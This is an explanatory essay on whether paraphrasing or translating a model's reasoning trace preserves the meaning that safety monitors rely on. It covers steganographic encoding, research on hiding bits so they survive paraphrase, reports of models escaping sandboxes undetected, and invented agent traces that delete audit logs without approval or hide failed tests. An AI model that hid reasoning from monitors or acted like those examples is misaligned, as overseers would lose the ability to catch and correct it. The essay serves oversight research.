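# Does paraphrasing or translating a model's reasoning preserve the meaning overseers depend on?

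## Why overseers paraphrase or translate model reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The complete chain of thought from one task is a trace. If someone asks a model to free up space on a company server, the model might use the trace to list the files there, consider which are safe to remove, and end with the command it is about to run. Developers train models to reason this way because it improves their results in mathematics, coding and logic. Overseers can also use the trace to check the model. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads the trace and decides whether to flag it or clear it.

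The monitor does not always read the trace itself. A separate model, called a paraphraser, may first have reworded it in the same language, or a translation system may have translated it from Chinese into English. Some readers cannot see the original. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models.

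The case for reading a model's reasoning trace rests on how the model computes. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, runs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. For a longer calculation, it has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back on the next pass. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, uses this to plan a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as copying itself off its servers, without using its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any chain of thought that made it possible. The plan requires only that dangerous reasoning cannot pass through the text unnoticed. The trace can be an incomplete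 account of the computation, and Schulz cites evidence that considerations absent from it can determine a model's answer. If the monitor works from a rewritten copy, any dangerous reasoning in the original must also be noticeable in the copy.

### Monitoring in late 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring models' chains of thought, and warned that this kind of monitoring might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that monitors given the chain of thought outperformed monitors given only a model's actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, added that reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability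 at the scales then in use.

OpenAI's researchers had become less hopeful by November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they tracked how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how much it can control what it writes in one, as proxies for monitorability. Better base models and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could raise the second. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as models scale. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' disclosures about particular models. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors,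 though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on 2 December 2026. The paper reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the tests. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

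Overseers cannot easily rely on monitoring a model's actions alone. In the Institute's most weakly protected simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a model can reach), a monitor checked the model's operations but did not read its reasoning. Of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the Institute tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off.

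Rewriting cannot help with reasoning that a model never writes. The trend toward sparser traces probably also makes rewriting errors more serious, since the monitor has fewer neighbouring sentences that would contradict a wrong one. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions: the model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be in readable human language, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to watching actions. Overseers translate text the monitor cannot read, and they paraphrase to guard against text that conceals part of the computation. Both methods add another condition, that the rewritten text must keep the meaning of what the model wrote.

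### Paraphrasing against hidden signals and private language

Overseers paraphrase a model's reasoning because they worry that it may be encoded, meaning that it is carried by features of the text that an ordinary reader does not understand. Schulz divides encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, where a model's reasoning gradually becomes a private dialect; steganography, where a trace reads like normal text but its wording holds a further meaning; and alien reasoning, which uses concepts so foreign that no plain version exists. Ordinary training could push models in these directions, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but usually not legible reasoning. Penalties on long traces also encourage compression, and penalties on suspicious content encourage concealment. As of October 2025, Schulz knew of no model that encoded its reasoning to a significant degree without being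 instructed or trained to, though evaluators had already found OpenAI's o3 using words in non-standard senses.

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early paper to measure this defence. It began by showing that a model can hide its reasoning. After training on encoded reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave answers that matched a user's political beliefs 80% of the time, compared with 54% with no intermediate reasoning, and its text did not look sycophantic.

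They then measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. A program built around a language model answered a question and hid a random string of bits in its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, a decoder tried to recover the string, and GPT-4 rated the quality of the text before and after. If the decoder recovers a long string of *n* bits in full in a fraction *f* of attempts, the channel carries roughly *f* × *n* bits per answer, so a 30-bit string recovered one time in ten counts as about 3 bits. Across 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions, paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer. The headline figure of about 3 bits per kilobyte of text comes from this experiment, and is an average that holds when the paraphraser is also given the question and an evaluator penalises abnormal-looking answers. Paraphrasing lowered quality very slightly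 on the mathematics questions and by 8% on the general instructions.

Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest hiding schemes they could, probably beyond what models of the day could have managed on their own. They conceded that advanced models might find better ones after long reinforcement learning. They measured hidden capacity carefully, but the models they tested are now three years old.

It provides much less evidence about meaning. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4 rated how good the working looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, so a paraphrase that reversed a step could easily score well. The better of the two instructions for the paraphraser, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was to keep only information relevant to the question. That makes sense for removing hidden information, but a safety monitor may care most about a remark unrelated to the user's question, which a paraphraser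 following this instruction would drop.

Roger and Greenblatt want the paraphraser to be weaker than the model whose text it rewrites, because a paraphraser able to read a hidden message could also reproduce it. But a weaker model may fail to identify which changes are harmless, and they give program code as an example. They also warn that a paraphraser much weaker than the original model could degrade the text too much. They reply that paraphrasing is often easier than writing an answer from scratch, which is plausible for a short maths solution but harder to rely on for a long trace about an unfamiliar system.

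Schulz instead wants paraphrasing to stop a private language from forming during training. A paraphraser with fixed weights rewrites the chain of thought before the model continues or answers. If the reasoning drifts into a dialect that the paraphraser cannot interpret, the rewritten version loses content, the answer gets worse and the reward falls. Training then favours reasoning that the paraphraser can interpret. The rewriting might also scramble hidden signals, since the paraphraser has no information about which features of the text carry them.

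Schulz warns that a model trained with a paraphraser may learn an encoding that survives paraphrasing. Mathew and colleagues, whom Schulz cites, trained two models with a paraphraser meant to suppress secret communication between them, but with enough optimisation pressure the models still communicated secretly. One remedy is to train without the paraphraser and switch it on only in deployment. If performance holds up, the developer has some evidence that the exact wording carried no hidden information. Another is to train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one. Schulz notes that few such techniques have been tested empirically.

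The training argument also requires a paraphraser that reliably preserves the meaning of plain language but little else. If it sometimes garbled plain sentences, it would lower the reward for legible reasoning too, weakening the incentive to reason legibly.

### Translation for a single monitor

Overseers translate reasoning because models can reason in many languages, and a human reviewer reads only a few of them well. Translating every trace into English also lets one monitor with one set of instructions cover them all. However, a reviewer who needs the translation will have trouble checking it, whereas one who doubts an English paraphrase of an English trace can read the original.

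A change of language can also be evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility score that drops to zero when a model reasons in a language other than that of the prompt, for example in English after a Chinese question. The paper treats an unexpected switch as an anomaly that a monitor should flag, but acknowledges that this rule might fail for translation tasks or for models that reason mostly in one language. A system that translates everything before the monitor sees it removes that evidence, unless it also records the original language.

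### Where the rewriting sits

Paraphrasing and translation both depend on the assumption that wording can change while meaning stays the same. In Roger and Greenblatt's set-up, the paraphraser should remove any hidden content and keep the useful content. Most sentences probably keep their meaning when competently reworded. Negation is a harder case, because "not" is a small part of a sentence that usually reads just as smoothly without it.

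Rewriting a reasoning trace can turn "I should not delete the audit logs" into "I ought to remove the audit logs." The new sentence is grammatical and plausible, so a reader without the original has no reason to question it. This error is a silent inversion, a fluent rewriting that means the opposite of the original with nothing in the text to show it. How much harm it does depends on where the rewriting is used.

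When the paraphraser works in the loop, as in Schulz's training proposal, the model continues from the rewritten text. If the paraphraser inverts a decision not to delete the logs, the model may delete them, and the safety measure will have caused the damage. The model may instead recover if the surrounding sentences contradict the inverted one. In both cases, a monitor that reads the rewritten trace is reading the text the model continued from. If inversions are frequent, the developer will see results on ordinary tasks get worse.

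An overseer can instead rewrite only the monitor's copy and let the model keep working from its own text, which is how translation for a monitor is normally done. If the rewrite turns a decision to leave the audit logs alone into a plan to delete them, the monitor raises a false alarm and someone spends an hour investigating. The reverse error is much worse. If the model wrote "I should delete the audit logs" and the rewrite adds a "not", the monitor reads a refusal and clears the trace, and the model deletes the logs. The error doesn't affect task performance, because the model never saw the copy, and nobody has a reason to reopen a trace that the monitor has cleared.

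Researchers can also use paraphrased traces to test whether some behaviour depends on the exact wording of the reasoning. They train one model on the original traces and a second on the paraphrases, then compare the two. In this test, the inverted sentence becomes a training example in which the reasoning endorses deleting the logs. One such example among thousands may have little effect. But if the paraphraser makes the same mistake repeatedly, the two models will differ, and the researchers may attribute the difference to the removal of a hidden signal when the paraphrasing had actually changed the plain meaning of the text.

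## Deciding which meanings must survive

Paraphrasing and translation both change a trace's wording, so an overseer has to decide beforehand which changes count as errors. Researchers often ask for general equivalence. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, GPT-5.1 judged whether original and paraphrased traces contained logically equivalent steps. For monitoring, a narrower standard is enough. A rewriting is faithful if a competent monitor with the same instructions would reach the same verdict (flag or clear) on it as on the original. The monitor has to be competent because one that clears everything will reach the same verdict on any rewriting, however bad.

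Many sentences in a trace can be paraphrased or translated wrongly without affecting the monitor's verdict. A decisive sentence is one whose reversal would change the verdict. An overseer can look for decisive sentences by reversing one sentence at a time and rerunning the monitor. Which sentences are decisive depends on the monitor's instructions. "The unit tests failed twice" hardly matters to a monitor checking for data theft, but it may be the most important sentence in the trace for one checking for false progress reports. It also depends on the surrounding text. If a trace contains two refusals, for example, reversing one leaves the other to contradict it.

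### Visible and silent errors

A reader can spot some translation errors without the original, such as an untranslated phrase, a string of nonsense or a sentence that stops halfway. The reader can then ask for a second translation. An automated monitor can do the same if its developer has set it to send unreadable passages back instead of skipping them.

A paraphrase can reverse a sentence's meaning without giving the reader any sign of an error. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase short sentences and kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity. One paraphrase that passed contains the non-word "Utuding", which any reader would question. Another reads fluently but reverses the original. The original sentence, from a set hostile to dolphins, was about the benefits of "reallocating dolphin budgets",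 and the paraphrase recommended "redirecting funds towards dolphins". The paraphraser had been instructed to love dolphins, so this mistake may not be typical.

Professional translators can miss such errors too. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) asked translators to mark dangerous mistakes, and traced some of the disagreements to annotators who had read a fluent translation without checking the source.

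Omissions can be equally hard to see. If a translation drops "but the owner has not agreed" from the end of a sentence, the rest is still grammatical. Losing that clause can harm monitoring as much as reversing its meaning. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a test set covering 68 kinds of accuracy error, treats omission separately from mistranslation.

### Changes that can reverse a verdict

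Each change in the table below can reverse a monitor's verdict and still leave a fluent sentence. The examples are invented and assume a monitor told to flag actions that the model conceals or has no authority to take.

| Change | The model wrote | The copy reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | I should not turn off the audit log during the migration. | I should turn off the audit log during the migration. | Clear becomes flag |
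| Antonym | I'll withhold the failed test results from the user. | I'll share the failed test results with the user. | Flag becomes clear |
| Modality | With this token I could read the payroll table. | With this token I will read the payroll table. | Clear becomes flag |
| Who does what to whom | I overruled the reviewer and merged the change. | The reviewer overruled me and merged the change. | Flag becomes clear |
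| Hypothesis to intention | If I wanted to hide this, I would edit the timestamps. | I want to hide this, so I will edit the timestamps. | Clear becomes flag |
| Doubt to assertion | The user may have authorised this payment, so I'll send it. | The user authorised this payment, so I'll send it. | Flag becomes clear |
| Tense | The owner will approve this deletion, so I'll run it now. | The owner approved this deletion, so I'll run it now. | Flag becomes clear |
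| Pronoun reference | There's my test database and the customer's live one. I'll wipe mine. | There's my test database and the customer's live one. I'll wipe theirs. | Clear becomes flag |
| Number | The spending limit is $500, and I'm placing an order for $5,000. | The spending limit is $500, and I'm placing an order for $500. | Flag becomes clear |
| Unit | Policy requires 30 days of logs, but I'll keep only 30 hours. | Policy requires 30 days of logs, and I'll keep only 30 days. | Flag becomes clear |

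Only the negation and antonym examples strictly reverse the meaning. The others change the actor, timing, certainty or amount, so an overseer who checks only for lost negations would miss them.

Negation is hard to check by looking for the word "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) defines negation as the reversal of a proposition's truth value, typically with a word like "not", but a faithful rewriting can often omit that word. In the paper's tests, six language models between them translated 44 negated Chinese sentences using an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling" for "not willing". A program that counts negation words would wrongly report an error in each one. It would also miss the change in meaning when "not" moves, as when "I decided not to tell the user" becomes "I did not decide to tell the user".

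Pronouns are a particular risk when a model reasons in note form and leaves out the subject. Al Sharou and Specia found this problem when they translated online comments into Arabic with three systems. One system turned "didn't forget" into "he didn't forget", and all three turned "will find the time" into "you will find the time". The same mistake in a trace would turn the model's own plan into an instruction to somebody else. Paraphrasers can also confuse references within one language. In one of Gisler and colleagues' examples, the original was a complaint that eagles rob productive species and do little work themselves, but in the paraphrase it was the robbed species that did little work.

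Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, describe fluent translation errors that led to wrong answers on questions answered correctly in English. A Slovenian translation of a mathematics problem changed feet to metres, which invalidated the calculation. A Danish translation of a science question changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time.

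*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas et al., 2026) covers most of the changes in the table. Two translation experts inserted one error at a time into Greek translations and approved each only if the Greek still sounded natural. The 15 error categories include tense, modality, participant roles and connectives between clauses. Automatic metrics detect some of these far more reliably than others. The categories are a useful starting list for an overseer, but the dataset uses general-interest sentences and has no category for errors that turn a hypothesis into a plan.

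### How translation research grades errors

The Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM, 2014) is a standard way to grade translation errors. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version. An annotator compares the translation with its source and marks each error with a type and a severity. The types fall under seven headings: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Additions, omissions and mistranslations belong under accuracy, and so does a silent inversion.

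A minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is. A major error seriously affects one of these, for example by significantly changing the meaning. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. A neutral grade covers matters of preference. Reversing the meaning of a decisive sentence should count as critical under these definitions, because the copy is meant to support a verdict and would now support the wrong one.

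The default penalties are 0 for a neutral issue, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If every error type carries equal weight, the basic score for a text of *L* words is:

score = 100 × (1 − *P* / *L*), where *P* = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors

*LQM* (2026), a variant that sorts errors by linguistic level, uses the same severity penalties and formula, except that a score cannot fall below zero.

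Lommel and colleagues' sample settings allow ten penalty points per 1,000 words. Suppose a copy of a 1,000-word trace reverses the meaning of one sentence and is otherwise perfect. If the annotator calls the reversal major, the copy gets 5 points and passes, while a faithful copy with eleven small slips gets 11 and fails. If the annotator calls it critical, the copy gets 25 points and fails, but a copy with the same single error would pass if the trace were 2,500 words or longer, because 25 points would then be ten or fewer per 1,000. Many organisations avoid this problem by failing any text that contains a critical error.

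That rule works only if annotators have a critical grade to use, and machine translation research often leaves it out. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, dropped it because what counts as critical often depends on context. They kept a penalty of 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, and gave 25 to a segment too garbled to pick out individual errors. These weights are reasonable for comparing translation systems on news articles, but they are backwards for a monitor. A garbled passage, which any reader would notice, gets five times the penalty of a fluent one that reverses the meaning.

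Recent schemes do little to separate the most severe errors from lesser ones. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a five-level scale but describes major and critical errors jointly. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses four levels and scores a segment by adding up the levels of its errors, so five slight changes of wording can outweigh one distortion that makes the translation unfaithful.

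Institutions that translate legal texts do keep a critical grade, though they weight it differently. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, weights a critical error ten times as heavily as a major one. Prieto Ramos's *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (2023) lists "opposite meaning" as a separate error type, but its example, a legal definition in which "for-profit" became its opposite, counts only as major, at 3 points. Its example of a critical error is a sum of money a thousand times too large. If the reversed definition were the only error in a 1,000-word text, the text would fall in the numerical band for acceptable translations, even though the written description of that band allows only minor errors.

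Lommel and colleagues also warn against scoring single sentences. Trained linguists disagree about where an error begins, its type and its severity, and these disagreements only average out over larger samples. This is a problem for an overseer, who may need to know whether one sentence in a long trace kept its meaning.

### The critical-error approach

A smaller body of research focuses only on whether a sentence contains a dangerous error. Al Sharou and Specia define a critical error as a drastic change of meaning that can mislead readers and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences. They extended a taxonomy from a 2021 shared task at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Their seven categories are toxicity, health and safety risks, named entities, sentiment or negation, numbers and units, instructions, and other critical changes of meaning,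 such as swapping subject and object.

Their annotators agreed fairly well on the yes-or-no question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. Agreement on the category was lower, between 0.42 and 0.62. These figures may overstate agreement, because the study used only 100 hand-picked sentences and two of the Chinese annotators may have worked together. The larger 2021 exercise found low agreement. Still, annotators would probably answer "does the copy affirm something that the original denies?" more consistently than "how serious is this error?", because the first question is more specific.

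Which changes in meaning are critical depends heavily on the intended reader. The instructions for the 2021 annotators, which Specia published in *Critical error categories and examples*, count changing "possibly" to "with certainty" as critical, but not weakening "I never said this" to "I did not say this". An overseer could adopt both rulings unchanged. But the instructions also treat changing "my page" to "the page" as harmless. If an agent writes "I'll delete my temporary files" and the copy reads "I'll delete the temporary files", the reader no longer knows that the files were the agent's own. Deleting a swear word can be critical in a social media post but will rarely matter in an agent's trace. An overseer can borrow the yes-or-no question and much of the list, but has to use the monitor's own instructions to decide which changes are critical.

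### One trace, two rewritings

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud storage bill and tells the monitor to flag any deletion that lacks a required approval. Of the two copies of the agent's trace below, the first is clumsy but faithful, while the second is fluent but contains one inversion.

| | Original trace | Clumsy copy | Fluent copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants the storage bill cut by Friday. | The user wants that the storage bill is cut by Friday. | The user needs lower storage costs by Friday. |
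| 2 | The biggest folder holds 400 GB of old audit logs. | The most big folder holds 400 GB of old audit logs. | The largest folder contains 400 GB of old audit logs. |
| 3 | Under the retention policy, deleting audit logs needs approval from compliance. | Under the retention policy, deleting audit logs need approval from compliance. | The retention policy requires compliance to sign off before anyone deletes audit logs. |
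| 4 | I checked the ticket, and compliance has not approved this deletion. | I checked the ticket, and compliance did not approved this deletion. | I checked the ticket, and compliance has signed off on this deletion. |
| 5 | My account has permission to delete the folder. | My account is having permission to delete the folder. | My account has the rights to remove the folder. |
| 6 | Removing it would meet the savings target in one step. | Removing it would meet the savings target in one only step. | Deleting it would achieve the savings goal in a single step. |
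| 7 | I'll delete the folder now and report the savings. | I'll delete now the folder and report the savings. | I'll remove the folder now and report the savings. |

The monitor should flag both the original and the clumsy copy, because in each the model's reasoning includes the fact that compliance has not approved the deletion, and the model goes ahead anyway. It would clear the fluent copy, because there the model appears to have checked for approval and found it, and nothing in the other six sentences suggests otherwise.

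The clumsy copy has one minor error per sentence, for a total of 7 penalty points under Freitag and colleagues' weights. The fluent copy has one major error, worth 5 points, so it gets the better score. Grading the inversion as critical would raise the fluent copy's penalty to 25 and put the copies in the right order, but only at this length. If the trace were 5,000 words long, with the clumsy copy making errors at the same rate and the fluent copy making no more, the fluent copy would again score higher under the MQM formula, at 99.5 to about 89.7.

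The third, fourth and seventh sentences are all decisive. The monitor would also clear the trace if the third said that deleting audit logs needs no approval, or if the seventh said that the model would leave the folder alone. Reversing the first, fifth or sixth would not change the monitor's verdict. The second is a borderline case, since the policy might not apply if the folder held no audit logs, but the fourth sentence would then be hard to explain.

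If the monitor also sees the model's actions, it can catch a reversal of the seventh sentence, because the deletion will be in the log. It cannot catch a reversal of the third or fourth from the log, since the command is the same whether or not compliance approved it. To catch those, the monitor would need to see the retention policy or the ticket itself.

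## Paraphrasing a trace: what it removes and what it damages

An overseer who wants traces paraphrased has to choose a paraphraser, write its instructions, decide whether to give it the whole trace or one piece at a time, and decide how much it should reword. Light paraphrasing may leave a hidden signal intact because it keeps much of the original wording, but replacing most of the wording gives the paraphraser more chances to change a fact.

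Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from two sets of experiments. Anthropic has trained models on paraphrased maths reasoning to see whether this makes them worse at maths. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares paraphrases with their originals and counts how many lost or changed content.

### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

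Anthropic's experiments follow a design that Fabien Roger, a co-author of the 2023 Redwood study, published in 2025. Roger wanted to know whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on encoded reasoning. The term predates his work; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 cites Lanham and colleagues' 2023 paper on chain-of-thought faithfulness for it.

Roger took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before reinforcement learning) to imitate the original traces and another to imitate the paraphrases, a method called distillation. Each copy then wrote its own reasoning and answered questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. If the original wording had carried useful information that the paraphraser destroyed, the copy trained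 on paraphrases should have done worse.

The two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, and each score had a sampling error of about 1 point. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They were much less accurate overall, but learning from paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

Two further tests checked whether the reasoning mattered. A model trained to answer with an empty trace did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The benefit therefore came from what the traces contained, not just from the extra computation that a long text allows.

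Roger also tried deleting words at random before training, a cruder way to disrupt hidden signals. Deleting 5% of the words made one of the weaker models slightly less accurate, and deleting 20% made it much less accurate. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the words were deleted from originals or paraphrases.

Roger discarded any trace whose paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed roughly one in ten. An overseer monitoring a model cannot discard that many traces, but could use the same rule to decide which ones to paraphrase again.

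### Errors that accuracy does not register

Roger published several paraphrases beside their originals. In one problem, the model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase reads "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation," although the model had not said the computation was wrong. In a geometry problem, the model remarks that it has been making things too complicated, and the paraphrase again has "This is wrong." But the paraphraser faithfully turned an earlier "let me double-check this" into "Let's verify this result."

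The paraphraser was almost certainly following instructions. Anwar and colleagues adapted one of their prompts from Roger's, and it tells the paraphraser to mark a change of course with a simple sentence like "this is wrong" or "this doesn't work". It also prescribes "Doing X" for announcing an action and "the value of X is Y" for recalling a fact. Roger's published paraphrases use both patterns, and one contains the line "This doesn't help with X", apparently with a placeholder left in from the instructions.

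These templates word every change of course the same way so that the choice of phrase cannot carry hidden information. But this also erases the differences between doubt, checking and rejection. The overseer's own prompt would then turn doubt into assertion, a change that can reverse a monitor's verdict.

Suppose an agent writes, "Compliance approved this deletion. Hang on, let me double-check the ticket." It checks, finds the approval and deletes the folder. If the paraphrase puts "This is wrong" in the middle, the agent appears to have rejected its own authorisation and gone ahead anyway, so the monitor may flag careful behaviour. The monitor could also miss bad behaviour. If an agent writes, "I could forge the approval. Hang on, there may be an easier way," the template would produce "I could forge the approval. This is wrong. Let's try something different." A reader would probably take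 that for a moral objection.

None of this has to affect accuracy on maths problems, because a model can learn to use "This is wrong" as a cue to recheck its work, whatever the words literally mean. Overall accuracy hardly changed even though some of the training traces contained correct results labelled as wrong. But one of the models trained on paraphrases gives the correct cosine and sine of 330°, writes "This is wrong", and then gives an incorrect argument that the cosine should be negative. This is only one example, and a model trained on the originals might have made the same mistake.

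The word-deletion test supports the same conclusion. Deleting 5% of words at random removes about one "not" in twenty, so a trace with 40 negations would lose two on average. Accuracy fell only slightly, even though the deletions also damaged the rest of the text. The comparison is rough, because many of the damaged sentences would have been visibly broken, whereas a sentence reversed by a paraphraser would still read fluently. But if accuracy changes so little when negations are missing, it is unlikely to reveal a paraphraser that reverses the meaning of one sentence in every tenth trace.

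*Shape of Thought*, a paper on training data for reasoning, gives two reasons why accuracy is a poor guide to meaning. It proposes that models can learn from partly wrong traces because they still contain valid steps. It also reports that paraphrasing human-written traces with a language model improved training, and attributes this to the new wording being closer to what the model would produce itself. A paraphrase could therefore lose some content but become easier to imitate, and the two effects could cancel out in the final score.

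Paraphrasing can also remove emotional outbursts that would help a reviewer find faults in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers and seems to become distressed. In the published example, it repeatedly calculates that an area is 24 and then writes 48, complaining "I keep writing 48 by accident." Anthropic often saw this where training had rewarded a wrong answer, as it had here. A paraphrase that kept the calculations but replaced the outbursts with a standard phrase would remove this clue and still pass most checks of factual content.

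### Light and heavy paraphrasing compared

Anwar and colleagues measured fidelity more directly, using short summaries of loan applications. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the summaries and then paraphrased them under two prompts. Under the light prompt, adapted from Roger's, it had to keep the structure, order and details of the original. Under the heavy prompt, it had to preserve every fact and every degree of uncertainty, but choose its own vocabulary and sentence boundaries, and its own order where order carries no meaning.

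The researchers then had the same model judge whether each paraphrase preserved or degraded the content of the original. For each prompt, it judged 600 pairs, in six sets of 100. In a separate test, they trained a classifier on ordinary summaries to accept or reject applications, and ran it on 2,000 other summaries before and after paraphrasing. The best possible accuracy was about 70%, because the correct decision followed the applicant's finances only about 70% of the time.

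| | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences not in the original | – | 27–54% | 68–84% |
| Paraphrases judged to preserve content | – | 97% | 84% |
| Classifier accuracy, all applications | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| Accuracy on applications it should accept | 71% | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy on applications it should reject | 67% | 66% | 59% |

Under the heavy prompt, overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the classifier became more likely to accept applications. Out of 1,000 applications it should have rejected, it would now accept about 410 instead of 330. If a monitor shifted in the same way, it would miss more dangerous traces while raising slightly fewer false alarms, and an overseer who tracked only overall accuracy might not notice. The fall in correct rejections is much larger than the reported standard errors of about 2 points, but the rise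 in correct acceptances is less certain.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the shift to lost detail. Their published examples include two applicants whose expenses "significantly exceed" their income, with both amounts stated. The heavy paraphrases drop the amounts and the word "significantly", leaving only the claim that costs surpass earnings. Evidence against an applicant often lies in such details. The same is true of evidence against an agent, since "I copied the files" is less alarming than "I copied 40,000 customer records to an outside server."

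Other errors changed the facts. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, overstating them twelvefold. Others turned "full-time" into "permanent" and nine years of experience into a decade, and one lost most of a section about the applicant's job. That same paraphrase also turned a concession into a reason by changing "while this ratio is below the typical threshold" to "Since this percentage is under the standard limit".

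A careful reader could catch some of these errors without the original. In the paraphrase with monthly expenses, yearly earnings also exceed costs by $9,658, which is impossible if the applicant earns $28,400 a year and spends $18,742 a month. In the one with "a decade", the figure is nine years a few lines earlier. But a reader couldn't detect the change from "full-time" to "permanent" from the text alone.

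Unfamiliar wording may have caused part of the shift towards acceptance, since heavy paraphrases were unlike the classifier's training data. Anwar and colleagues argue that any change in accuracy on these 2,000 summaries must reflect damaged content, because the summaries contained no hidden signal. But elsewhere in the same work, they found that the classifier tended to accept every application when the summaries were longer and more hedged than those it had trained on. When they told it to rewrite each of those summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%.

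The two explanations call for different remedies. If the paraphraser is losing detail, the overseer needs a better paraphraser or a prompt that asks for lighter paraphrasing. If the monitor handles the new style poorly, the overseer can tune and test it on paraphrased traces. The jump to 65.2% also shows that rewriting can help when the reader handles the new style well.

#### How far to trust the 97% and the 84%

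The judge wrongly marked one pair as degraded when the paraphrase had only spelled out the numbers in words. In another pair, Anwar and colleagues appear to count "more than $11,000" as a vague replacement for $11,457, but the original and the paraphrase both contain the exact figure and a rounded one. The heavy prompt's true preservation rate may therefore be somewhat higher than 84%. It could also be lower, because a model judging its own paraphrases may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make.

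Neither figure measures how often paraphrasing reverses meaning. The judge is instructed to check financial figures, personal details, additions and omissions, but not negation. Anwar and colleagues do not include a lost or added "not" in their list of error types. Loan summaries also contain few of the sentences that matter most in an agent's trace, such as refusals, plans and remarks about who approved what.

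The evidence that heavier rewriting does more damage is weaker than the averages suggest. Anwar and colleagues attribute the damage to how much the heavy prompt changed the text, and the difference between the two prompts supports this. But the pattern is weak among the sets paraphrased with the heavy prompt. The set with the least new wording (68% new two-word sequences) kept its content in 81% of cases, while a set with 83% new wording kept it in 86%. With only 100 pairs in each set, these differences could be noise. The light prompt may also have done better partly because it repeatedly forbids shortening or dropping anything, not only because it changed less of the wording.

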